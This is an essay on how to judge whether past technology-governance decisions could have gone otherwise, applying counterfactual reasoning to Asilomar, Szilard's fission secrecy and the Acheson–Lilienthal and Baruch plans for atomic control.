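# How to judge whether past decisions about governing technology could have gone otherwise

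## What it means to call a decision contingent

Scholars who study how governments, companies and scientists set rules for new technologies often treat past decisions as guides to present ones. Three cases recur in debates about artificial intelligence.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They recommended that most experiments go ahead under graded safety precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, issued guidelines for the work it funded.

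In June 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take over the dangerous stages of atomic energy production. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and proposed its own treaty. The talks ended without agreement, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

From the late 1970s to the early 1990s, two families of protocols (rules for exchanging data between computers on different networks) competed for adoption. Researchers funded by the US Department of Defense developed TCP/IP, which the Internet runs on today. International standards bodies developed the other family, OSI, with the support of many governments.

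People have concluded from this history that scientists can restrain themselves, that rivals will not share control of a weapon, and that early working systems beat official standards. In drawing such lessons, they assume that somebody's decision made a difference. If the National Institutes of Health would have issued much the same rules without the Asilomar meeting, Asilomar is no evidence that such meetings work, and anyone who convenes another on its model may achieve nothing by it.

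Testing the assumption means asking whether the decision could have differed, whether the outcome would then have differed, and whether the difference would have lasted. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. In 1845 two landowners in Oregon tossed a coin to decide whether to name their new town Boston or Portland. The choice could easily have gone the other way, but it is hard to see how it affected the growth of the port. In December 1941, the day after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Congress declared war on Japan with a single vote against. Almost nothing could have changed that decision, yet the war in the Pacific would have ended very differently if the United States had stayed out of the fighting. France's revolutionary government replaced the calendar in 1793, which changed the date on every French document, but Napoleon restored the old calendar at the start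 of 1806.

The war vote also shows that a decision that could not have gone otherwise can still be useful evidence of what decisions of its kind bring about. The vote is much weaker evidence of what a determined person could have changed in 1941.

### Definitions of contingency

*Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* (Ballinger 2008) counts eight uses of the word "contingency", among them chance, free will, path dependence and unpredictability, and concludes that the word has too many meanings to be useful. A few writers have nevertheless defined it clearly enough to use.

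In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemina Ben-Menahem proposed that an outcome is more contingent the more it depends on initial conditions, and more necessary the less it depends on them. The final position of a marble in a bowl, an example from the philosopher of biology John Beatty, is at the necessary end of this scale because the marble comes to rest at the bottom wherever inside the rim it starts.

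In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), Beatty separated two ideas that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had treated as one when he asked whether evolution would repeat itself if rewound. The first is that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. The second is that the outcome depends on particular earlier events, so different starting points lead to different outcomes. For example, neither whales nor fish have legs, but whales carry remnants of a pelvis because their ancestors walked. Beatty combined the two ideas by saying that in a contingent sequence, the earlier states are necessary, or nearly so, for the outcome but do not guarantee it.

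Ereshefsky and Turner's *Historicity and explanation* (2019) sets out Beatty's later vocabulary before criticising it. In that vocabulary, an event is "contingent per se" if it might not have happened, and a later event is "contingent upon" it if the later one depends on it. These terms closely match the first two questions, which ask whether the decision was contingent per se and whether the outcome was contingent upon it. Eric Desjardins, Beatty's frequent co-author, expresses the same structure in probabilities. If a first step has a 0.5 chance of going one way, and the next step then has a 0.5 chance of producing the outcome, the outcome has a 0.25 chance of happening by that route. If the first chance is 0.2 instead, the outcome's chance falls to 0.1.

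Political scientists more often define contingency by surprise. In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, for example, García-Montoya and Mahoney call an event contingent if it "was not expected to occur, given well-specified expectations". The phrase "well-specified expectations" matters most, since scholars with different theories will be surprised by different things. The definition is also rather strict, because a vote with a 60 per cent chance of passing surprises nobody when it passes, even though it could easily have failed.

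These definitions roughly agree that a decision is contingent if, given the conditions at the time, it could quite easily have gone another way. "Easily" makes contingency a matter of degree, and some methodologists reject degrees for single past events because they think the real probability of something that has happened is 1. Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, replies that commanders looking back on a successful mission still ask how likely it was to fail, and that assuming inevitability from the start means giving up on finding out whether the outcome was inevitable. Dunning's argument is stronger, because if every past event had probability 1, the coin toss in Oregon and the vote in Congress would be equally inevitable.

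### Sensitive causes

A decision can make a difference and still be a poor model for later ones. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, calls a causal claim sensitive if it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail in only somewhat different ones. The contrast comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis writes a strong letter of recommendation, and a candidate gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone else. That person takes another job and displaces a third, and so on. As a result, people who would not otherwise have met marry and have children. The eventual deaths of those children depend on the letter, but any of many small changes in circumstances would have interrupted this chain of events. By contrast, if someone shoots a victim at point-blank range, only very remarkable circumstances would prevent the death.

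Both the letter and the shot pass the second question, since the deaths would not have occurred without them. But only the shot supports a rule about what to expect next time. Woodward ties insensitivity to what he calls the "exportability" of a causal relationship, and anyone who applies a lesson from one technology to another is exporting such a relationship.

Whether a change counts as small is partly a matter of judgment. In Woodward's example, a driver skids on ice at 60 miles an hour, and a speed of 55 is a nearer alternative than a speed of 30. Changes count as larger if they are improbable or would require altering stable institutions. A delegate missing a train would therefore be a smaller departure from what happened than a different constitution. People who disagree about which changes are far-fetched can still agree on what would have followed from a given change.

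### Chance, free choice and surprise

A decision can be contingent even if the world contains no real randomness. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, argues that contingency is almost completely independent of determinism, the doctrine that each state of the world allows only one later state. Contingency depends on whether the courses history could have taken diverge or converge. Historians' descriptions are always incomplete, so the same description can fit different outcomes. That assassins attacked Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914 is compatible with both his death and his survival, even if the exact position of every particle determined which would happen. Randomness also does not guarantee contingency. Nobody can track how the molecules of a gas move, but Woodward notes that for almost all of their possible starting positions, the gas as a whole behaves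 as thermodynamics predicts.

Beatty disagrees about determinism, at least for historical narrative, which he and his co-authors think matters only in a world that is not deterministic. Ereshefsky and Turner answer that people need narratives because they lack full information, whether or not the world is deterministic. Their answer seems enough for judging past decisions, but it doesn't undermine a distinction Beatty draws in a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, between replaying history from an identical starting point and replaying it after deliberately changing something. The altered replay shows what would have followed from the change, but not whether the change could have come about. A historian who simply deletes the Asilomar meeting and works out the consequences has therefore not shown that the meeting could have failed to happen.

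Contingency is also distinct from free choice. The members of Congress who voted for war in 1941 chose freely, but the result was close to certain. Conversely, the historian J. B. Bury, whom Ballinger quotes, imagined a meteorite killing Napoleon early in his career, which would have been a pure contingency involving no choice.

Unpredictability is the easiest of the three to mistake for contingency because the two so often occur together. An outcome can depend heavily on one earlier event and still be predictable, as when a case depends on a single judge whose views everyone knows. Desjardins's definition places no upper limit on the probability of a contingent outcome. People can also fail to foresee an outcome that was already settled. Ballinger describes a hunter who misses a buck because a gust has blown a branch into the bullet's path. The hunter sees the miss as an accident, but someone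 who knew about the wind and the branch would have expected it.

### The date and the description

Whether a decision was contingent depends on the point in time from which one looks forward. Beatty's essay reports an experiment by the biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues, who grew twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from identical ancestors in identical conditions. The medium contained citrate, which the bacteria could not at first use as food. None of the populations could use it after 30,000 generations, but one could by 31,500. The researchers had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they thawed earlier members of that population and let them evolve again, and the ability arose repeatedly. Citrate use evolved in one of the twelve populations that started from the first generation, but it was much more likely looking forward from a later sample of that one lineage.

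Simple arithmetic gives the same pattern. Dunning, following the sociologist Stanley Lieberson, takes a path of three steps, each with a 0.8 chance of turning out as it did. At the start, the chance of reaching the end is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. After the first step it is 0.64, and after the second it is 0.8. Three historians who agree on these odds could therefore call the same outcome a toss-up, likely and very likely, because each judges it from a different date.

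Whether a decision counts as contingent depends just as much on how specifically the outcome is described. *The (Im)possible Ways of History*, a master's thesis (Bakaiev 2019), compares a war between European powers that begins on 28 July 1914 with such a war at some point early in the century. Nationalism, imperial rivalry and the conflicts in the Balkans could have led to a war early in the century by many routes, few of which would have started it on that particular day. Similarly, "some biosafety rules for recombinant DNA" is a far easier outcome to reach than "these rules in 1976". People who say that Asilomar changed everything may mean the specific rules of 1976, while those who say it changed nothing mean that there would have been some rules anyway.

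Such disputes should be settled by choosing the description that fits the purpose of the inquiry. Someone who cares whether laboratories worked safely should ask about safe laboratories and leave out the wording of the guidelines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) shows why the finest description is not always the best. Suppose a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach. If the death counts as a different event whenever its time or manner changes, then the victim's dinner becomes a cause of death. Described finely enough, every outcome depends on nearly everything before it, so the answer to the second question is always yes. Once the description is fixed, the answer is no longer a matter of taste. Ben-Menahem holds, in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* (2016), that claims about what would have happened are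 sensitive to the description used, but that evidence can still confirm or disconfirm them.

### Overdetermination and backup causes

The usual reason why an open decision makes no difference is that something else stood ready to do its work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two assassins who aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him; the second, seeing this, holds fire. The first assassin plainly caused the death, and the dictator would have died without that shot. The second assassin is a backup cause: a cause that did not produce the outcome but would have done so had the actual cause been absent. An outcome is overdetermined when several causes were each ready to produce it, so that removing one would not have prevented it. (Philosophers often keep "overdetermination" for cases where both assassins fire and both bullets kill, and call the case of the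 held fire "preemption". For the second question the two come to the same thing.)

Backups are seldom certain to work, so their effect is best put in numbers. Suppose a meeting makes a set of rules certain, and that five other bodies, acting independently, each had a 0.3 probability of producing such rules without it. The chance that all five would have failed is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The rules therefore had an 83 per cent chance of coming about without the meeting, even though each backup would probably have failed, and the meeting added 17 percentage points. If the meeting had only a 50 per cent chance of success, it would have added about 8 points. In general, a decision adds *d*(1 − *p*)ⁿ to the probability of the outcome, where *d* is the chance that the decision succeeds, *p* the chance that each backup does, and *n* the number of backups.

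Describing the decision more specifically changes the result. If each of the five bodies had only a 2 per cent chance of producing these exact rules by 1976, the chance that at least one would have done so without the meeting drops to about 10 per cent. A meeting that made the rules certain would then have raised their probability by about 90 percentage points.

The weak spot in the calculation is its assumption of independence. Bakaiev cites Alexander Maar's argument that the six armed men waiting for Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo made his death more probable than one would have. No doubt they did, but all six belonged to one plot, and cancelling the visit would have stopped them all. Bakaiev adds that by the time Gavrilo Princip fired, others had already failed and the plot seemed to be over, so without Princip the archduke would have lived.

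To see the effect of a shared cause, suppose that the five bodies would act only if the public were alarmed, that there was an even chance of alarm, and that each body would then have a 0.6 chance of succeeding. Each body's overall chance of success is still 0.3. But half the time none of them acts, so the chance of rules without the meeting falls to 49 per cent.

| The five backups, each with a 0.3 chance overall | Chance of the outcome without the decision | Points the decision added |
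|---|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 83% | 17 |
| Dependent on public alarm, which has an even chance of arising | 49% | 51 |
| Certain to succeed or fail together | 30% | 70 |
| Dependent on public alarm, which is known to have arisen | 99% | 1 |

Dependence between backups can also make the outcome more likely. If each body holds back because it expects another to act, but steps in when the others do not, five backups that each have a 0.3 chance of acting could together make the outcome certain.

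The last row of the table matters most for historical cases, because the condition the backups share often prompted the decision too. If public alarm led to the meeting, then the alarm was present and the even chance no longer applies. Lewis's standard way of reading a counterfactual holds the past fixed until just before the event. Removing the meeting therefore leaves the alarm in place and five bodies ready to respond to it, so the meeting added a single point. A historian who instead removes the meeting by imagining a calm public also removes the backups, and will credit the meeting with the whole outcome.

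## How to build and test a counterfactual

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some past event had been different. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that without experiments there are only two ways to support the claim that one event caused another. A researcher can find actual cases that resemble this one but lack the supposed cause, and check whether the effect is missing too. Or the researcher can imagine this case without the cause and argue about whether the effect would still have followed. Anyone who makes a causal claim about a single case without comparing it to others is therefore relying on a counterfactual.

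One of Fearon's examples is the "cult of the offensive", the belief among European leaders before 1914 that whoever struck first would gain a great advantage. To test whether this belief helped to cause the First World War, a researcher could check across many international disputes whether such beliefs went with escalation. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera instead imagined the crisis of July 1914 with leaders who understood how strong defence was. He argued that they would have felt less pressure to mobilise first, and that the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would probably have stayed small. Because Van Evera had spelled out this alternative, Scott Sagan could object that states with defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, which might have made smaller wars more likely.

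Comparing actual cases still relies on a counterfactual assumption, which is that if the supposed cause had been different in some of the cases, the other causes would not have changed systematically along with it. Ranking causes takes even more imagination. To argue that A mattered more than B, Fearon says, a historian must compare a world with A but not B to a world with B but not A.

Some counterfactuals can be quantified. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel tested the common belief that the United States could not have grown as it did without railways. He imagined the country in 1890 with more canals and wagon roads instead, and estimated what it would have cost to move goods that way. He found that the railways had saved only a few per cent of national output.

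### The six criteria

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six tests of a good counterfactual in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Lebow adopts some of them and disputes others in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (2000).

Anyone proposing a counterfactual should state clearly what changes (the antecedent) and what follows (the consequent). Otherwise the claim may be too vague to check. Some historians have argued, for example, that timely public health measures could have saved many lives during the Black Death. According to Lebow, people in fourteenth-century towns would first have had to believe that they could affect the spread of disease, and their rulers would have needed the power to restrict travel and trade against the wishes of merchants. Once the antecedent includes these conditions, it is no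 longer plausible.

The assumptions that connect the antecedent to the consequent must also be consistent with both. Suppose someone claims that if Richard Nixon had won the 1960 presidential election, he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, because he was more hawkish than John F. Kennedy. But a more hawkish president might well have sent American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and if they had overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in. Fogel made a similar mistake by adding that, without railways, Americans would have had a reason to invent the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars would almost certainly have built railways too. His objection defeats the point about cars but does not affect the estimate based on canals and wagons.

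The third test is the minimal rewrite, which requires a counterfactual to change as little of the actual past as possible. Lebow traces it to the sociologist Max Weber, who reasoned that the more a historian changes people's values, goals and circumstances, the harder it is to predict what they would do. A historian asking how the Cold War would have gone without Ronald Reagan as president would do better to imagine that the bullet that wounded him in 1981 had struck a few millimetres away than to invent a different election in 1980. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, describe a strict version that allows only policies that the decision-makers had available, considered and narrowly rejected. This version would exclude accidents, such as the path of the bullet.

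A small change can still make a bad counterfactual. The philosopher Blaise Pascal suggested that the history of Rome would have changed if Cleopatra's nose had been different. Lebow objects that this change is arbitrary, because nothing in the situation gives a reason for her nose to have been different.

A counterfactual should also agree with well-established theory. Niall Ferguson argued that Germany might have avoided the First World War by building a larger army, because a more secure Germany would have been more peaceful. Lebow finds no grounds for this claim. A larger army could just as well have made German leaders more confident of winning, and France and Russia would probably have enlarged theirs in response. But Lebow also thinks that no theory of international politics is established enough to serve as a test, so he asks only that writers state the theories they use. This weaker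 requirement is more realistic, and it was enough for Sagan to challenge Van Evera.

Requiring a counterfactual to fit statistical regularities rules out alternatives that treat the unusual as normal. The historian Jay Winter wanted to know how many British deaths between 1914 and 1918 were due to the war. He used prewar life insurance records to estimate how many people of each age would have died in peacetime, and compared these estimates with the actual deaths. He needed the peacetime estimate because attributing every death in those years to the war would have assumed that nobody would have died without it.

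Finally, a counterfactual should have implications that new evidence could contradict. After the Cuban missile crisis, many American officials and scholars said that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would not have sent the missiles if Kennedy had acted more firmly in earlier confrontations. If they were right, Soviet records should show that Khrushchev doubted Kennedy's resolve. According to Lebow, the evidence that emerged under Mikhail Gorbachev suggests the opposite: Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he expected Kennedy to stop the deployment if he found out. The claim failed, but it met this criterion because evidence could contradict it.

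### Long chains

Even a counterfactual that passes every test becomes weak if it needs many steps. If an antecedent leads to a consequent through four steps, each with a probability of 0.7 given the ones before, the chain has a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. It will probably fail even though each step is more likely than not. Lebow imagines a world in which Mozart lives to sixty-five, founds a new artistic style, and weakens romanticism and nationalism so much that neither world war takes place. If that chain had five steps, each with a probability of 0.5 given the ones before, its probability would be about 3 per cent.

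However, 24 per cent is only the probability of reaching the consequent by that route. If there is also a 30 per cent chance of reaching it another way when a step in the first route fails, the total probability is 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.3, or about 47 per cent. A historian who multiplies the steps and ignores other routes will underestimate the consequent's probability.

It is also much easier to argue that an outcome would not have happened than to say what would have replaced it. Someone can argue that there would have been no general war in 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo, and have no idea what Europe would have looked like in 1950. The second of the three questions, whether the outcome would have differed, requires only the easier claim. The actual outcome was not necessarily inevitable just because each particular alternative was improbable. If it also needed four steps, each with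 a probability of 0.7, its probability was 24 per cent.

### Reversion

After a change, events may return to their former course, so the difference may not last. Lebow calls this reversion a second-order counterfactual. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker argue that the Spanish Armada of 1588 came close to landing an army in England, and that the army would almost certainly have conquered the country. But the next king of Spain, Philip III, was much less able than his father and would have inherited an empire already too large to hold easily. Martin and Parker therefore expect that England would soon have freed itself.

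To look for reversion, a historian can list the causes of the actual outcome that the change leaves in place, such as Spain's overstretched empire in the Armada case. The historian can then ask who would have wanted to undo the change, whether they had the means, and when they would have had an opportunity. A claim of reversion is itself a counterfactual, so it should face the same tests as the original. Otherwise, people could answer any counterfactual with "it would have happened anyway." In surveys by Tetlock and Lebow, the scholars most attached to general theories were the most likely to give that answer. Reversion can also be partial. Lebow notes that even a short Spanish occupation might have had lasting effects elsewhere in European politics.

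### The historians' objections

Many historians reject counterfactuals. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that "a historian should never deal in speculations about what did not happen". E. H. Carr, a historian of the Soviet Union, considered them a parlour game and a sore loser's history, according to Tetlock's summary in *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class III, Part 2* (2015). In *What Is History?* (1961), Carr pointed out that people liked to imagine the Russian Revolution going differently, but not the Norman Conquest, because they still minded about the revolution. Richard Evans also criticises counterfactuals as wishful thinking in *Altered Pasts* (2013), especially those of British conservatives who imagine their country staying out of the First World War.

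Ferguson's work shows that the charge is sometimes fair. He suggests that if Britain had stood aside in 1914, Europe might have become something like today's European Union. For that to happen, Lebow points out, Germany would have had to defeat both France and Russia, be satisfied with that, run the continent in a way that benefited its neighbours, and grow into a liberal country. Ferguson gives no argument for these steps.

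Another objection is that nobody left records of a 1920s Europe that had avoided the war, so documents from that world can't refute a false account of it, as they can for the actual 1920s. Evans adds that writers who use counterfactuals to defend the role of chance often forget about chance after their first change, and assume that nothing further could go wrong.

Evans also complains that counterfactuals give too much weight to kings, generals and politicians. A leader dying young is easier to imagine than a different class structure, so historians who use the method will tend to find that leaders mattered. The minimal rewrite makes this worse, because it discourages the large changes needed to test whether economic or social structures mattered more. Lebow accepts that changing a country's regime or its relative power usually takes a "miracle" counterfactual, a change that nobody could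 plausibly have brought about.

The usual reply to Carr and Taylor is that historians who refuse to discuss counterfactuals still rely on them. Carr himself wrote that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin. The six criteria at least make such assumptions explicit, so critics can challenge them as wishful.

Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, argues that factual and counterfactual claims differ only in degree, because both connect causes to effects through assumptions and indirect evidence. For example, he and Janice Gross Stein searched archives in four countries and interviewed former officials, but found no hard evidence of the motives behind some of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's main decisions. The philosopher Martin Bunzl argues that historians can ground a counterfactual in what they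 know about how people reason and how the world works. Capoccia and Kelemen add that there may be as much evidence about the options people considered and rejected as about those they chose. This is a strong argument that historians can study whether a decision could have differed, since minutes and letters can show how close a committee came to deciding otherwise. The argument is weaker for the consequences of a different decision, because Capoccia and Kelemen claim only that there may be enough evidence for informed speculation about the immediate ones.

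The objection about leaders is harder to answer, but it applies mainly to historians who use only small changes. Fogel imagined the United States without any railways, which no decision could have brought about, and learned about the structure of its economy. The size of the change should depend on the question. A historian can use a large change to test whether something mattered, but needs a small one to test whether it could have gone otherwise.

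### Szilard and the secrecy of fission research

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking since 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more. In early 1939 he learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them, a process called fission, and began to fear a German bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard and a few friends asked physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Leading physicists in Britain and the United States agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. On 22 April 1939 the group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and scientists in Germany and Britain wrote to their governments about it.

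Szilard had more success in 1940. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was a convenient candidate, and at Columbia University Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the group, decided to keep it secret. German physicists later measured a much higher absorption, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. If Columbia had published, Weart writes, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed".

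This claim is clearer if the antecedent is that Columbia published the carbon figure in the spring of 1940. "Szilard's campaign" would be too vague, because the 1939 part of it failed. The consequent should also be split into separate outcomes, because the Germans might have continued with graphite without building a reactor, or built a reactor but not a bomb.

The decision could have gone otherwise, because Fermi wanted to publish and Pegram had let the group publish in a similar dispute a year earlier. The antecedent therefore easily passes the minimal-rewrite test.

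A consistent counterfactual should also account for what else publication would have changed. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner might have published if Szilard had lost the argument at Columbia. But in July 1940 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed making an explosive in much the same way, so withholding Turner's paper probably denied Germany less than it seems.

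We can test the claim's implications against the German records. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, find that Werner Heisenberg estimated carbon's absorption in December 1939 at 3.0 millibarns (a unit for how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron), the same figure that Fermi and Anderson measured a few months later. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested the best German industrial graphite and measured 9.2 millibarns. They attributed 7.5 of these to the carbon itself, just under the maximum of 7.8 that a colleague had calculated a reactor could tolerate. A published American figure would have given Bothe good reason to suspect impurities instead.

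But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the impurity within months. In April 1941 he reported that the graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. His report in effect gave the Germans another source for what the American paper would have taught them. If ignorance of the carbon figure had been the main obstacle, his result should have revived interest in graphite. In February 1942 a German army review acknowledged the boron but still rejected graphite, because making purer carbon was "practically impossible".

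Current knowledge of graphite supports the army's judgment. Heating graphite removes most impurities but not boron, so manufacturers had to start with coke that contained little boron. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind. Park and colleagues calculate that the German graphite contained nearly five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity as the graphite in the first American reactor. The Americans also seriously considered other moderators until they learned of an unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42.

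The American programme is the only comparable one from which to draw a statistical regularity, and it gives little support to the idea that Germany could have built a bomb during the war. The United States took 31 months to get from its first reactor, in December 1942, to its first nuclear test. At that pace, Germany would have needed a working reactor by October 1942 to test a bomb before it surrendered in May 1945, and it had far fewer resources than the United States.

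The evidence is mixed. The army's reviewers gave carbon's absorption as their reason for rejecting graphite, and Heisenberg blamed Bothe's measurement after the war, though this also shifted responsibility away from himself. An American paper in mid-1940 would have appeared more than a year and a half before the review, when the army was more patient, and might have started a search for cleaner coke. It is generous to assume a 0.7 chance each that the physicists would have persisted with graphite, that the army would have paid for reactors and plutonium plants, and that a bomb would have been ready in time. On those assumptions, if the chance of finding enough pure graphite was 0.1, the chance of a bomb by this route was about 3 per cent.

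Reversion lowers the odds further. After the German defeat near Moscow in December 1941, the army would support uranium research only if it promised results in the foreseeable future. Publishing the carbon figure would not have prevented the defeat or the shortages, so a graphite project begun in 1940 would probably have lost its priority in 1942, as the actual programme did.

Withholding the figure may therefore have kept the German physicists from raising some useful doubts about Bothe's result, but it very probably did not decide whether Germany got a bomb. Joliot's refusal in 1939 to keep silent is more likely to have mattered, since the French paper prompted the letters that started official research in Germany. Even so, his silence might only have delayed that research, because an American news service had already reported in February 1939 that an explosive chain reaction might be possible.

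Katja Grace reached a similar verdict in a study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. "In expectation" means averaged over the ways events could have gone from the time he acted. In 1940 Szilard could not know that German graphite contained too much boron, so secrecy could be sensible even if it turned out that Germany would have failed without it.

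## Could atomic energy have come under international control after 1945?

Szilard had wanted to keep fission research from Germany, but by 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr was more worried about what the bomb would do to relations among the Allies. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and to start talks on controlling atomic energy, without detailing how control would work. Bohr left the second meeting believing he had impressed Roosevelt, but the next month Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

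In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, including Szilard and the physicist James Franck, signed the Franck Report. They argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would destroy the trust that an international agreement needed, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August without a demonstration.

In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, led a committee to prepare the American position, and five consultants under the public administrator David Lilienthal wrote its plan. They completed the plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), on 16 March 1946, and it became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.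 President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the commission. Baruch altered the plan and presented it on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons instead.

At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) recounts that the talks continued without result until November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb on 29 August that year.

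### What the authority would have owned

Lilienthal's consultants thought that inspection alone would not stop governments from making bombs in secret. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world and search for new ones. The Authority would also run the plants that turned ore into bomb material, and do its own research on explosives so that its staff would recognise a threat. This would have made cheating easier to detect because, as Williams (2005) explains in *The Quick and the Dead*, a government would have broken the rules merely by having its own enrichment plant.

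The Authority was to spread its plants among several countries so that no country would have a large lead if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. Governments could still run power stations under licence and inspection, using "denatured" fuel that the consultants believed would be hard to make into bombs. Other scientists soon criticised denaturing as impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that it has not worked since.

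Baruch left mining and refining to private companies, which the Authority would only license or inspect. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators that no veto could block, and a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Under both his plan and the earlier American one, the United States would give up its bombs only at the end of a series of stages. Gromyko proposed a treaty that put disarmament first. Governments would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of its taking effect, punish violators under their own laws, and keep the veto.

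### An approach to Stalin before Hiroshima

Roosevelt was very unlikely to take Bohr's advice. McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, called Roosevelt the largest single cause of the silence towards Moscow before Hiroshima, and Churchill the second largest, according to a review of Bundy's *Danger and Survival* (1988) in The New York Review of Books. Truman, who became president in April 1945, had a more open choice. The Interim Committee, which advised him on the bomb, recommended telling Stalin about it before using it. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force, though he could easily have said more.

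But Stalin would have learned little from a fuller statement. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), describes what spies had already told Moscow. In October 1941, Moscow received a British report that a bomb was feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later supplied what seems to have been a rather detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Before the first American test, agents reported that the test would use plutonium and take place in July.

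Stalin knew all this but still did not treat the bomb as urgent. He had approved a research project in September 1942, but Holloway estimates that it employed at most about a thousand people in early 1945. In May its leaders asked for only 400 more people for the main laboratory. Soviet leaders felt no need to hurry even when the American test was imminent, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) account of Holloway's book. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them in uranium mining and prospecting.

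This timing suggests that Stalin was responding to the power of the bomb rather than to American silence about it. Holloway began his research sharing Bohr's view but later gave it up. He thinks that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Truman told him, and might have taken a franker statement as a threat. Holloway still believes that frankness at Potsdam would have done some good, because the bomb might then have damaged relations less. That benefit might not have lasted, since the United States bombed Hiroshima within a fortnight.

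The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb first, which might have spared Hiroshima and so was a much larger change than different wording from Truman at Potsdam. It was also a much less open choice, because Bundy found that hardly anyone else in the American government questioned the plan to bomb Japan. A successful demonstration would also have shown Stalin that the bomb worked. Three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam recalled that Truman's brief remark was enough to make Stalin talk of speeding up the Soviet project.

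### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan without Baruch's changes

Truman could have offered the consultants' plan as they wrote it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch changed it partly out of vanity, because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. American security did not require his most disputed change, which was to remove the veto. Critics, including Acheson, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse anyway and a veto would hardly matter.

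There is some evidence that Moscow would have preferred the original plan. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, describes Soviet officials as cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, whereas they rejected Baruch's version at once. But when *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, first attacked the Baruch Plan in detail, it objected to the stages, asking why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the transition. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have allowed this too, since it set no date for American production to stop. It was also more intrusive in one respect, because the Authority would have owned the Soviet Union's uranium mines.

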